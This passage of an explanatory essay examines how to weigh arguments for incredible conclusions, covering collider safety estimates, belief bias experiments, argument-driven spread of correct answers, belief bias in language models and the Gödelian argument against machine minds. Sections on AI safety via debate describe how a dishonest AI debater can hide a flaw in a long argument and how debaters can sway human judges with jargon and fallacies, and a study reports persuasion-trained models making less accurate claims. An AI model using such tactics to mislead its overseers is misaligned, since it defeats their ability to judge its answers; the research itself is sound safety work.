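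A false-survival rate as low as 0.01% is hard to achieve. Four readers who each miss a flaw 10% of the time would achieve it if their oversights were independent, but readers with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 1% of arguments for false conclusions contain a flaw that everybody in the field would overlook. However many people in the field read the argument, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 60, and the posterior stays below about 38%. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a bug in Java's standard search routine that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. A different kind of check, such as a computer's verification of every step in a proof, can reduce the false-survival rate more than another reader with the same training can.

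### When a calculation may itself be mistaken

Ord and colleagues were interested in reports that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might have a hidden flaw. Let X be the catastrophe and let A say that the argument is sound, which for a scientific report means that its theory and model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. Then:

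P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, then the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

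One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of the chance of a flaw. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even serious work with high stakes goes wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had not accounted for how one form of lithium would react. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

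Their main example is the risk from particle colliders. Some physicists had suggested that a collider might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. A 1999 paper, which became a key part of the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the paper's upper limit for the risk.

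This line of reasoning had a gap, although its conclusion that the collider was safe held up. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original figure.

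The outcome depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, out of a world population of 6.5 billion. If the safety argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below about 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A sceptic could reply that 0.15% is already a high probability for the destruction of the Earth, and that finding an error in a proof of safety does not show that there is a danger. Del Rio's distinction between undermining a claim and refuting it applies here too.

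Ord and colleagues partly answer this when they consider whether their method proves too much. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, yet people may drop pencils. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous. For colliders, physicists had described ways in which they might do harm. P(X|not A) therefore has to be estimated from independent evidence about those mechanisms, rather than from the general fact that experts make mistakes.

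Separate arguments for the same conclusion reduce the problem. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons in 2008 why the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth by making black holes:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would quickly decay.
2. If they did not decay, they probably could not shed their electric charge either, and cosmic rays would then have produced dangerous ones already.
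3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The conclusion can be wrong only if all three reasons fail. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The three reasons can't justify nearly that much confidence, because the chance that they share a mistaken assumption about the physics must be vastly greater.

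The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% is enough to raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

Doubt about an argument lowers very high probabilities and raises very low ones. An argument can't be more likely to be sound than its conclusion is to be true. If a reader gives an incredible conclusion a 5.7% chance of being true, she can give the argument at most a 5.7% chance of being sound. She would be wrong to infer from retraction rates that the argument is at least 99% likely to be sound, because those rates describe papers whose conclusions are mostly unremarkable.

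### Failed objections and unconvinced experts

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, proposed that people who cannot test a conclusion directly should look at whether the objections to it succeeded. Finding no flaw in an argument may only mean that you are bad at finding flaws. In Armstrong's view, it is much stronger evidence than anything in the argument itself if many knowledgeable people with a motive to refute it have tried and failed. His example was the case for expecting serious danger from AI. He attributed 30% of its strength to the argument and 70% to the failure of its critics.

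If a successful objection to an argument would lower your credence in its conclusion, then critics' failure to find one has to raise it, because your present credence should already be the average of the credences you might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose you are at 50% and think there is a 30% chance that critics will produce an objection that takes you down to 10%. If they fail, you should go up to about 67%. But if you thought these critics had only a 2% chance of finding such an objection even if one existed, their failure should take you only to about 51%.

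When critics fail to refute an argument, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to succeed if the argument was bad. Commenters on Armstrong's post gave several reasons to doubt that such failures are strong evidence. A computer could generate millions of incoherent attacks on an argument, and their failure would be no evidence that the argument is sound. A hundred experts who all make the same mistaken objection add little evidence beyond the first few, although Armstrong's defenders could answer that experts with a better objection would have used it. Someone who controls a debate can also allow only weak objections.

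A more serious difficulty is that someone has to judge whether each objection has failed. Armstrong granted that he was relying on his own judgment, but creationists also judge that the objections to creationism fail. A person who already believes a conclusion will tend to find the replies to its critics persuasive and count each exchange as further support. If she judges that ten objections have failed, the same bias may have influenced all ten judgments, in which case she has much less than ten pieces of evidence.

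One reader made the opposite point, under the name "Failure to Convince". If the experts' failure to refute an argument is evidence for it, then their remaining unconvinced is evidence against it. As in Armstrong's reasoning, this follows because everyone would have counted it as support if the experts had all been convinced. Another reader added that this holds only if the experts really considered the argument, since dismissing it with the first objection that comes to mind is very weak evidence. It also matters whether a good argument would have changed their minds. For example, a convinced creationist's refusal to accept evolution is almost no evidence against it.

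Experts often fail to refute an argument but still refuse to believe its conclusion. Whether their failure or their disbelief should count for more depends on why they refuse. If they have independent evidence against the conclusion, such as experiments that the argument does not address, their disbelief gives the reader new evidence. If they merely find the conclusion absurd, as she does, their disbelief adds little. Armstrong's 70% therefore seems too high as a general rule. Failed objections can be much better evidence than one amateur's reading, but they are evidence only against flaws that those critics would have found and the reader would have recognised.

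### Counting the same improbability twice

In the example of the careful readers, the 1% prior already included everything that made the conclusion improbable. After the argument survived, the reader's credence was 5.7%. Discounting the conclusion again for its absurdity would count the same improbability twice. If she multiplied the odds by 1 to 99 again, her credence would fall to about 0.06%, well below where she started, and a good argument for the conclusion would have counted as evidence against it.

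People can make this mistake less obviously when they estimate the likelihood ratio. The 10% figure was an estimate of how often such readers find no flaw in an argument for a false conclusion. A reader who raises it to 60% simply because she finds this conclusion incredible has counted her disbelief twice, and no argument could then move her. She may properly raise it if careful people often go wrong in the subject, as they did with infinite sums before Cauchy, because that reason would apply equally to an argument whose conclusion she liked.

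Other people's opinions can also be counted twice. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping the credence you would reach on your own separate from the one you hold after taking account of what others think. Suppose a claim looks 80% likely to someone, but she lowers her credence to 60% because her colleagues doubt it. If she reports only the 60%, and her colleagues then lower their own credences because of her report, they are treating their own doubts as new evidence. Similarly, ten experts who reject an argument only because its conclusion is incredible should not count as ten extra reasons for a reader whose prior already reflects that incredibility. They could count separately if each had tested a different premise.

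### How the argument reached the reader

The calculation also assumed that the readers examined only one argument. Suppose instead that an advocate devises 20 arguments for the conclusion, shows each to the ordinary readers, and publishes only one that survives. If the conclusion is false and each argument independently has a 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 88%. If the conclusion is true, at least one is almost certain to survive. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 6 to about 1.1, and the reader's credence should rise only from 1% to about 1.1%. She could not detect this selection by examining the published argument.

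Better checking helps here too. If readers passed an argument for a false conclusion only 0.01% of the time, the same search would still leave her about 83% confident.

Selection can happen without dishonesty. Hundreds of philosophers may each devise an argument, and the ones people still discuss years later will be those nobody could easily refute. A reader who meets a famous argument for an astonishing conclusion should therefore allow for the failed attempts she never heard about. Similarly, when opponents of a conclusion choose to present the weakest available argument for it, that argument's failure is little evidence against the conclusion.

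## Can people tell good arguments from bad ones when the conclusion is strange?

Passing a reader's scrutiny counts in an argument's favour only if bad arguments pass less often than good ones. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, doubts that this is true for most people on many subjects. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young. It seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

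Alexander escaped by reading other writers of the same kind, who all seemed to prove their theories but contradicted one another. They traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. If at most one of these four theories was right, at least three bad arguments had convinced him. He needed no knowledge of ancient history to see that false arguments in this field could easily convince him, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

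In psychology, "learned helplessness" means giving up after repeated failures. Alexander reasons that false arguments in such a field convince him as often as true ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should keep his prior. But he also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, which doesn't follow. Someone who gave a theory a 2% chance before hearing a worthless argument for it should still give it 2% afterwards.

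Alexander himself applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise mostly trusts his own reasoning. He thinks less educated people should be more guarded, because politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could argue them into anything. Their natural defence is to refuse any belief that sounds weird. But what sounds weird depends on upbringing, and he notes that in some circles it is weird to say that astrology doesn't work. People who rely on this defence therefore keep the false beliefs of those around them as well as the true ones.

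His example of responsible doctors is more promising. They ignore most exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, and wait for further trials and for institutions to review the results. These doctors have a way to eventually change their minds, unlike someone who rejects whatever sounds weird.

Alexander concedes that although people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A law student commenting on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the United States Supreme Court upheld a eugenic law allowing compulsory sterilisation. The student found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for the law. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and the student could not say whether his Catholicism, his temperament or luck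 had led him to the right answer. Butler gave no reasons, so his colleagues could not tell whether his dissent came from good judgment or stubbornness.

How widely the policy should apply depends on whether false arguments convince people as well as true ones. Psychologists have tested this for simple arguments.

### Accepting what follows and what is believable

Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, set the pattern for most later experiments on it. Their participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic with no training in such problems. In the first experiment, each of 24 students read four short passages written like newspaper articles. The students had to assume that everything in a passage was true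 and decide whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. One of the arguments was:

1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
3. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. If line 3 instead reads "some addictive things are not cigarettes", the conclusion is believable but no longer follows. Swapping terms this way let Evans and colleagues vary validity and believability separately. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that the students accepted as following from the passage.

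| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the second experiment, students who saw only the bare premises did much the same, which showed that the newspaper style had not caused the bias. For the third, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that students should say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but the bias remained.

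In the first experiment, a student's acceptance of an argument was evidence that it was valid only when the conclusion was unbelievable. Students accepted 46% of the valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions and 8% of the invalid ones, a ratio of nearly six. When the conclusion was believable, they accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often. Rejection of an argument for an unbelievable conclusion was only weak evidence that it was invalid, because students rejected 54% of the valid arguments as well as 92% of the invalid ones, a ratio of 1.7. If these students are typical, a person's acceptance of an argument for something she finds incredible is stronger evidence that the argument is valid than her rejection would be that it is invalid.

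The students' explanations suggest that some rejected valid arguments because they didn't reason from both premises. In the second experiment, 48 students explained why they accepted or rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Of the 29 who accepted it, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Most of the other 18 brought in irrelevant information. Evans and colleagues recognised that some of these explanations may have been rationalisations. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Whether a student accepted one hardly predicted whether the same student accepted the other, so the students didn't divide neatly into logical and prejudiced people.

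Outside the laboratory, the students would have had good reason to reject the argument about cigarettes. If all cigarettes are addictive, an argument that some are not must contain a mistake, and here the mistake is the premise that no addictive things are inexpensive. The students were wrong about validity, but the argument is unsound. Belief bias may therefore be partly a sensible habit that people misapply when asked only whether an argument is valid. The conclusions were also only mildly strange. Other students rated the unbelievable ones at about 3 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about conclusions as extraordinary as the denial of motion.

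### Worse reasoning or a stricter threshold?

Evans and colleagues found that an argument's validity affected students' answers much more when its conclusion was unbelievable. One explanation they considered was that people accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Most later theories also held that believability changes how well people reason.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Chad Dubé and others challenged this view in 2010. Dubé's group argued that people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well whatever the conclusion, but set a lower threshold for saying "valid" when they find the conclusion believable. Subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones can hide this. Suppose the apparent strength of arguments follows a bell curve,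 for valid and invalid ones alike, and valid arguments seem one standard deviation stronger on average. With a low threshold, people might accept 98% of the valid arguments and 84% of the invalid ones, a gap of 14 points. With a higher threshold, they might accept 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. They would seem to be reasoning much better, though their ability to tell the arguments apart had not changed.

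Asking people how confident they are in each answer lets researchers measure how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones separately from how readily they call any argument valid. Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies of this kind, with 993 participants. They estimated that valid and invalid arguments differed in apparent strength by 0.62 standard deviations when the conclusion was believable and 0.67 when it was not, so believability made almost no difference to how well people told them apart. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, also favour the view that believability changes how readily people call an argument valid.

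The dispute is not fully settled. In Evans and colleagues' first experiment, the students did not distinguish valid from invalid arguments at all when the conclusions were believable. A change of threshold does not easily explain this, although the experiment had only 24 students. *The neural correlates of belief bias* cites a 2013 study in which believability also affected accuracy under conditions such as higher cognitive ability, complex arguments and unlimited time. These conditions fit a philosopher studying a difficult argument better than they fit the average participant.

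If the threshold account is mostly right, people can tell good arguments from bad ones just as well when the conclusion is strange, but they demand more before agreeing. Demanding more would be reasonable if conclusions that people find incredible usually came from bad arguments. It is an error in these experiments because the researchers made half the arguments for unbelievable conclusions valid.

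But people don't distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones very well in either case. Trippas and colleagues also gave online participants sets of arguments about abstract letters, so that belief could play no part. People picked the one valid argument out of two 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the one valid argument out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Alexander's premise is therefore too strong for simple arguments, since valid ones are slightly more convincing than invalid ones.

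Telling people to think harder may not help them judge arguments much better. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (*Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, 2022) asked 58 Finnish volunteers to judge everyday arguments, some of them fallacious. One fallacious argument was that cat owners are more easygoing than other people because petting cats relieves stress. The volunteers were told either to go by first impressions or to deliberate, and the researchers tracked their mouse movements as they answered. People told to deliberate took longer but did not change their minds more often. When people answered wrongly, the cursor tended to move towards the right answer first, which suggests that they had partly sensed the problem.

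### When argument spreads a strange truth

People do much better when somebody shows them why a surprising answer is right. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) used two puzzles that most people get wrong with great confidence. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the other, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say you can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way, because if she is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

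In the first experiment, 226 psychology students in Lyon worked on the puzzles alone and then in groups of about 19. Half of the groups could discuss the puzzles, and the others could only look at their neighbours' answers. Seeing the answers did not speed up learning. In the groups that talked, correct answers spread quickly from neighbour to neighbour, even when only 2 students out of 14, or 3 out of 24, had started with the right one. Many of the students who switched to the right answer had been completely confident of the wrong one. One group in which nobody started with the right answer never found it.

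Further online experiments tested what persuaded people to change their answers. Nobody who began with the common wrong answer to the puzzle about Linda changed it when told only that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had given the correct one. When people also saw an argument for each answer, 62% switched to the correct one. When they saw the same arguments but heard that 45 out of 50 had given the wrong answer, 47% still switched. The difference between 62% and 47% was small enough to be due to chance. When the experimenters told people the right answer, 39% switched if no argument was given, compared with 78% if one was.

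Claidière and colleagues also had people who had just been convinced write an argument for the next person. After eight rounds of this, the arguments were as convincing as at the start. People seemed to rebuild the arguments from their own understanding instead of copying them. Some participants received only an incomplete argument, such as the remark that Linda's marital status makes no difference. Incomplete arguments persuaded fewer people, but 18 of the 26 they did persuade then wrote out the complete argument.

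True arguments were decisively more persuasive than false ones on these puzzles, even against a confident majority. Alexander had the opposite experience with Velikovsky, and the difference seems to be what the listener could check. The puzzle about Linda includes everything needed to solve it, and the argument has two cases, whereas Alexander thought he would have needed to study Near Eastern history for thirty years to check Velikovsky. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that people have little at stake in the price of a ball and may cling harder to beliefs that matter to them. They point out that even revolutionary theories have spread quickly among scientists once the support was good, especially in mathematics, but mathematicians can check the steps of an argument.

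A reader can test her own reaction to an argument by trying to restate it in her own words, fill in its gaps and say which facts each step depends on. If she can, her being convinced is some evidence that the argument is good. It is much weaker evidence if she can only report that it all seemed to fit together.

### Belief bias in language models

Language models show belief bias too. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 short arguments. Twelve of the models were more accurate when validity and believability agreed than when they conflicted, as in "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk." The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and reached 46.9 for one of the weaker models, but it was below 2 for the best models.

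Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, compared models' internal activity when they labeled arguments valid with their activity when they labeled arguments invalid. They made the same comparison for statements the models labeled true and false, and found that the two differences were similar. Adding the pattern for "true" to a model's activity could change its verdict on validity, so the overlap can affect the model's answers. A model that answers immediately seems to judge whether an argument is valid partly by whether its conclusion is true.

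Working through the steps largely removed this bias. When the model Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those with implausible ones. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it recognised 99% and 93% respectively. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests how models revise their beliefs when new evidence conflicts with them, found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended reasoning suppressed that bias too. Models seem to gain more from deliberation than the Finnish volunteers did, though the tasks were very different.

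The surest way to avoid this bias is to remove the argument's content and check only its form. For a competition on the bias, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that turned each argument into symbols and looked up its form in a table of the 24 valid ones. It got a perfect score on one of the four tasks. Such a table exists because logicians have completely classified arguments of this kind. There is no similar table for arguments about ancient history, and even if there were, checking the form would not reveal a false premise.

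A persuasive manner can also mislead AI models used to grade other models' answers, as it does people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) examines models that judge answers to questions about pictures. When the picture, question and answer stayed the same, adding an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the models' judgments about as much as adding deliberate persuasion.

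### Arguers stronger than their judges

In the puzzle experiments, the people making the arguments were no better at arguing than their listeners. But Alexander worried about experts who had spent their lives refining their arguments. Anyone can now argue with a conversational AI that is well informed and never tires, and its developers can train it to persuade.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds about a political issue. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. Filling the conversation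 with facts and evidence worked best. But where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate.

This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people. A model that makes more claims may simply make more mistakes, and some of the people it persuaded may have moved towards the better view. Still, a listener who was convinced by how much evidence such a model cited was relying on a sign that became less reliable as the model became more persuasive. She could have checked any one claim, but hardly all of them during a conversation.

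One proposed remedy is to have a second strong arguer defend the other side. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's claims, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument, because the debaters can break a disputed claim into smaller ones, pick one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

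*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes how a debate can fail to expose a bad argument. Suppose the dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in a thousand steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so there must be a flaw, but has to choose a step to attack. A step chosen at random will almost certainly be correct, and the judge will then see the dishonest debater successfully defend it.

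The honest debater could instead say that the argument must have a hidden flaw. This is conclusion-based rejection, and here it would be correct. But a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, sound argument, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart. Letting debaters win by alleging a flaw they cannot locate would defeat good long arguments, while forbidding it would let bad ones succeed.

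*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate between two AIs with different jobs. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

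The estimator therefore never has to find the flaw. Suppose the prover offers 100 smaller claims, all of which must be true. If the estimator gives each a probability of 99% and the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%. This is how Moore could think each of Russell's assumptions probably true and still reject the argument. A prover with a good argument can pick a claim that the estimator has seriously underrated and defend it, but a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably tell which estimate is wrong.

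But the estimator might slightly doubt each of many steps in a good argument. If it gives each of a thousand necessary steps a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is again about 37%, although no estimate is off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest side has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the estimates are slightly wrong. In the earlier telephone survey, the argument that at least 600 people are Democrats is stable, but the argument that exactly 629 people are Democrats is not. They prove that an honest debater with a stable argument can win without much more computing power than its opponent. It is not known how many important questions have stable arguments, and an argument with many necessary steps will usually not be stable.

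The proof also assumes that training teaches both AIs to play well and that people reliably judge the simple claims at the end. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human judges in ordinary debates, without the estimator. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common weakness in human judgment, by making them longer, adding professional-sounding jargon, including logical fallacies, or taking advantage of people's tendency to hold on to the first thing they hear. In half of the rewritten debates, the side using the trick accused the real culprit.

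Each of 369 people read one debate and earned a bonus if they named the right suspect. On average, the tricks moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. The average may overstate the usual effect of such tricks, because Liu and colleagues used only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. Earlier studies that they cite found that debate can help judges who lack expertise or information, and an opponent who could reply might have reduced the effect.

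## How does the Gödelian argument against machine minds work?

The Gödelian argument attacks mechanism, the thesis that a computer program could reproduce the human mind, or at least its mathematical output. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose built the argument on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Neither side disputes the theorems, so anyone who disbelieves the conclusion has to find fault with what Lucas and Penrose added to them.

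### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

A formal system has a precise language, some starting statements (its axioms) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last statement is a theorem. The rules are so exact that a computer can check a proof without understanding it. A standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, which deals with addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

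A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Sound systems are consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, describes this as the end of hopes for a mathematical "theory of everything". Gödel showed how to construct such a statement for any such system F, and logicians call it F's Gödel sentence, or G(F).

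He began by giving every formula a code number. Since checking a proof is a mechanical task, "F can prove the statement with code n" then becomes a claim about numbers, like "n is divisible by 7" but much longer. He still needed a statement about its own code. Suppose the formula "x is odd" has the code 523. Putting 523 in place of x gives "523 is odd", which has a code of its own, and we can call that code diag(523). In general, diag(n) is the code of the statement you get by putting the number n into the formula whose code is n. Now take the formula "F cannot prove the statement with code diag(x)", and suppose that its code is 8,041. (Real codes are enormous.) Putting 8,041 in place of x gives:

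G(F): F cannot prove the statement with code diag(8,041).

But diag(8,041) is the code of the statement you get by putting 8,041 into formula 8,041, and that statement is G(F). So G(F) is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

Suppose F did prove G(F). The proof would be finite, and F contains enough arithmetic to check it, so F would also prove that it can prove G(F). That second statement is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore cannot prove G(F). This is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, admits that people who follow this reasoning still feel that there must be a catch, although Gödel proved that there is none.

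The Gödel sentence also shows that consistency is weaker than soundness. Adding the negation of G(F) to a consistent system F gives a system that is still consistent but has a false axiom.

Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, follows from the first. The reasoning that led from F's consistency to the truth of G(F) is elementary enough for F to reproduce, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G(F), which it cannot do if it is consistent. A different system may be able to prove F's consistency. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent by using a principle that goes beyond Peano arithmetic.

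A person and the system F can therefore both establish that if F is consistent, G(F) is true. To assert G(F) itself, the person must also know that F is consistent.

### Turing's objection and Gödel's alternatives

Alan Turing had proved a related limit in the 1930s: no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed the claim that such results show machines cannot think, which he called the "mathematical objection". He replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who answers a question one machine cannot has won only a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once.

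Gödel himself argued in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture at Brown University that at least one of two things must be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. A problem is absolutely unsolvable if no proof that people could ever find, in any system, would settle it.

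To see why, suppose the first alternative is false, so that some machine could produce all the mathematics that people could ever prove. Suppose also this mathematics is consistent. The machine corresponds to a formal system F, and G(F) is true but F cannot prove it. People cannot prove it either, because they can prove only what the machine can. Mathematicians can translate G(F) into a problem about equations, so the second alternative is true. The philosopher Peter Koellner notes that Gödel, though generally cautious, called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

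The disjunction does not refute mechanism, because a mechanist can accept the second alternative, that some mathematical problems are unsolvable for us. Gödel thought such problems would suggest that mathematical facts exist independently of us, because people should know everything about mathematics if they had created it. Lucas thinks Gödel rejected mechanism because he did not believe such problems exist. But Gödel could not rule out a sound machine with exactly our mathematical powers. He thought people might even discover such a machine, though they could never prove that it was sound.

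### Lucas's challenge

Lucas (2003) recalls that few people knew about Gödel's lecture in Gödel's lifetime, and it did not appear in print until 1995. By then Lucas had long been defending the first alternative. He read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it in 1961. Its argument against any machine that someone proposes as a model of the mind runs roughly as follows:

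1. A machine has a finite number of parts and works by definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that models a human mind must be able to do arithmetic and must be consistent.
3. So G(F) is true, and the machine cannot produce it.
4. A human mind can see that G(F) is true.
5. So the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

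Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add that sentence to the machine as an axiom, but this creates a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. The mechanist might instead add a rule that generates the whole infinite series of Gödel sentences obtained this way. But the rule has a finite description, so the machine that includes it still corresponds to a formal system, and Lucas can find that system's Gödel sentence too.

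This was also Lucas's answer to Turing. Mechanists claim that some particular machine can do everything a mind can do. To refute them, Lucas needs only one difference, however trivial, between the mind and each machine they put forward. It doesn't matter that another machine could produce a sentence that the first could not. Lucas granted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect, so a computer that proves theorems no human could prove is not a counterexample to his argument.

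In a 1990 lecture, published in *Etica & Politica* as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas distinguished the argument's strict refutation of one specified machine from its general claim that the mind can always find such a refutation. He called the general claim "hand-waving". He could not give a complete set of rules for finding these refutations, because a machine could follow them. But he thought a reasonable person could learn how to find them and see that the approach would always work.

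Line 4 needs the most defence, since seeing that G(F) is true requires knowing that F is consistent. Lucas proposed asking the mechanist whether the machine would affirm its own Gödel sentence. If it would, its system is inconsistent, so it would affirm every statement and be nothing like a mind. If it would not, its system leaves at least one statement unproved, so the system is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas held that a mechanist who doesn't know the answer must find out before the claim can be taken seriously.

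Some mechanists replied that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas agreed that people contradict themselves, but he regarded these as mistakes "rather than set policies". When people notice a contradiction, they usually withdraw one of the two statements, and they never conclude from it that 0 = 1.

### Penrose's first version

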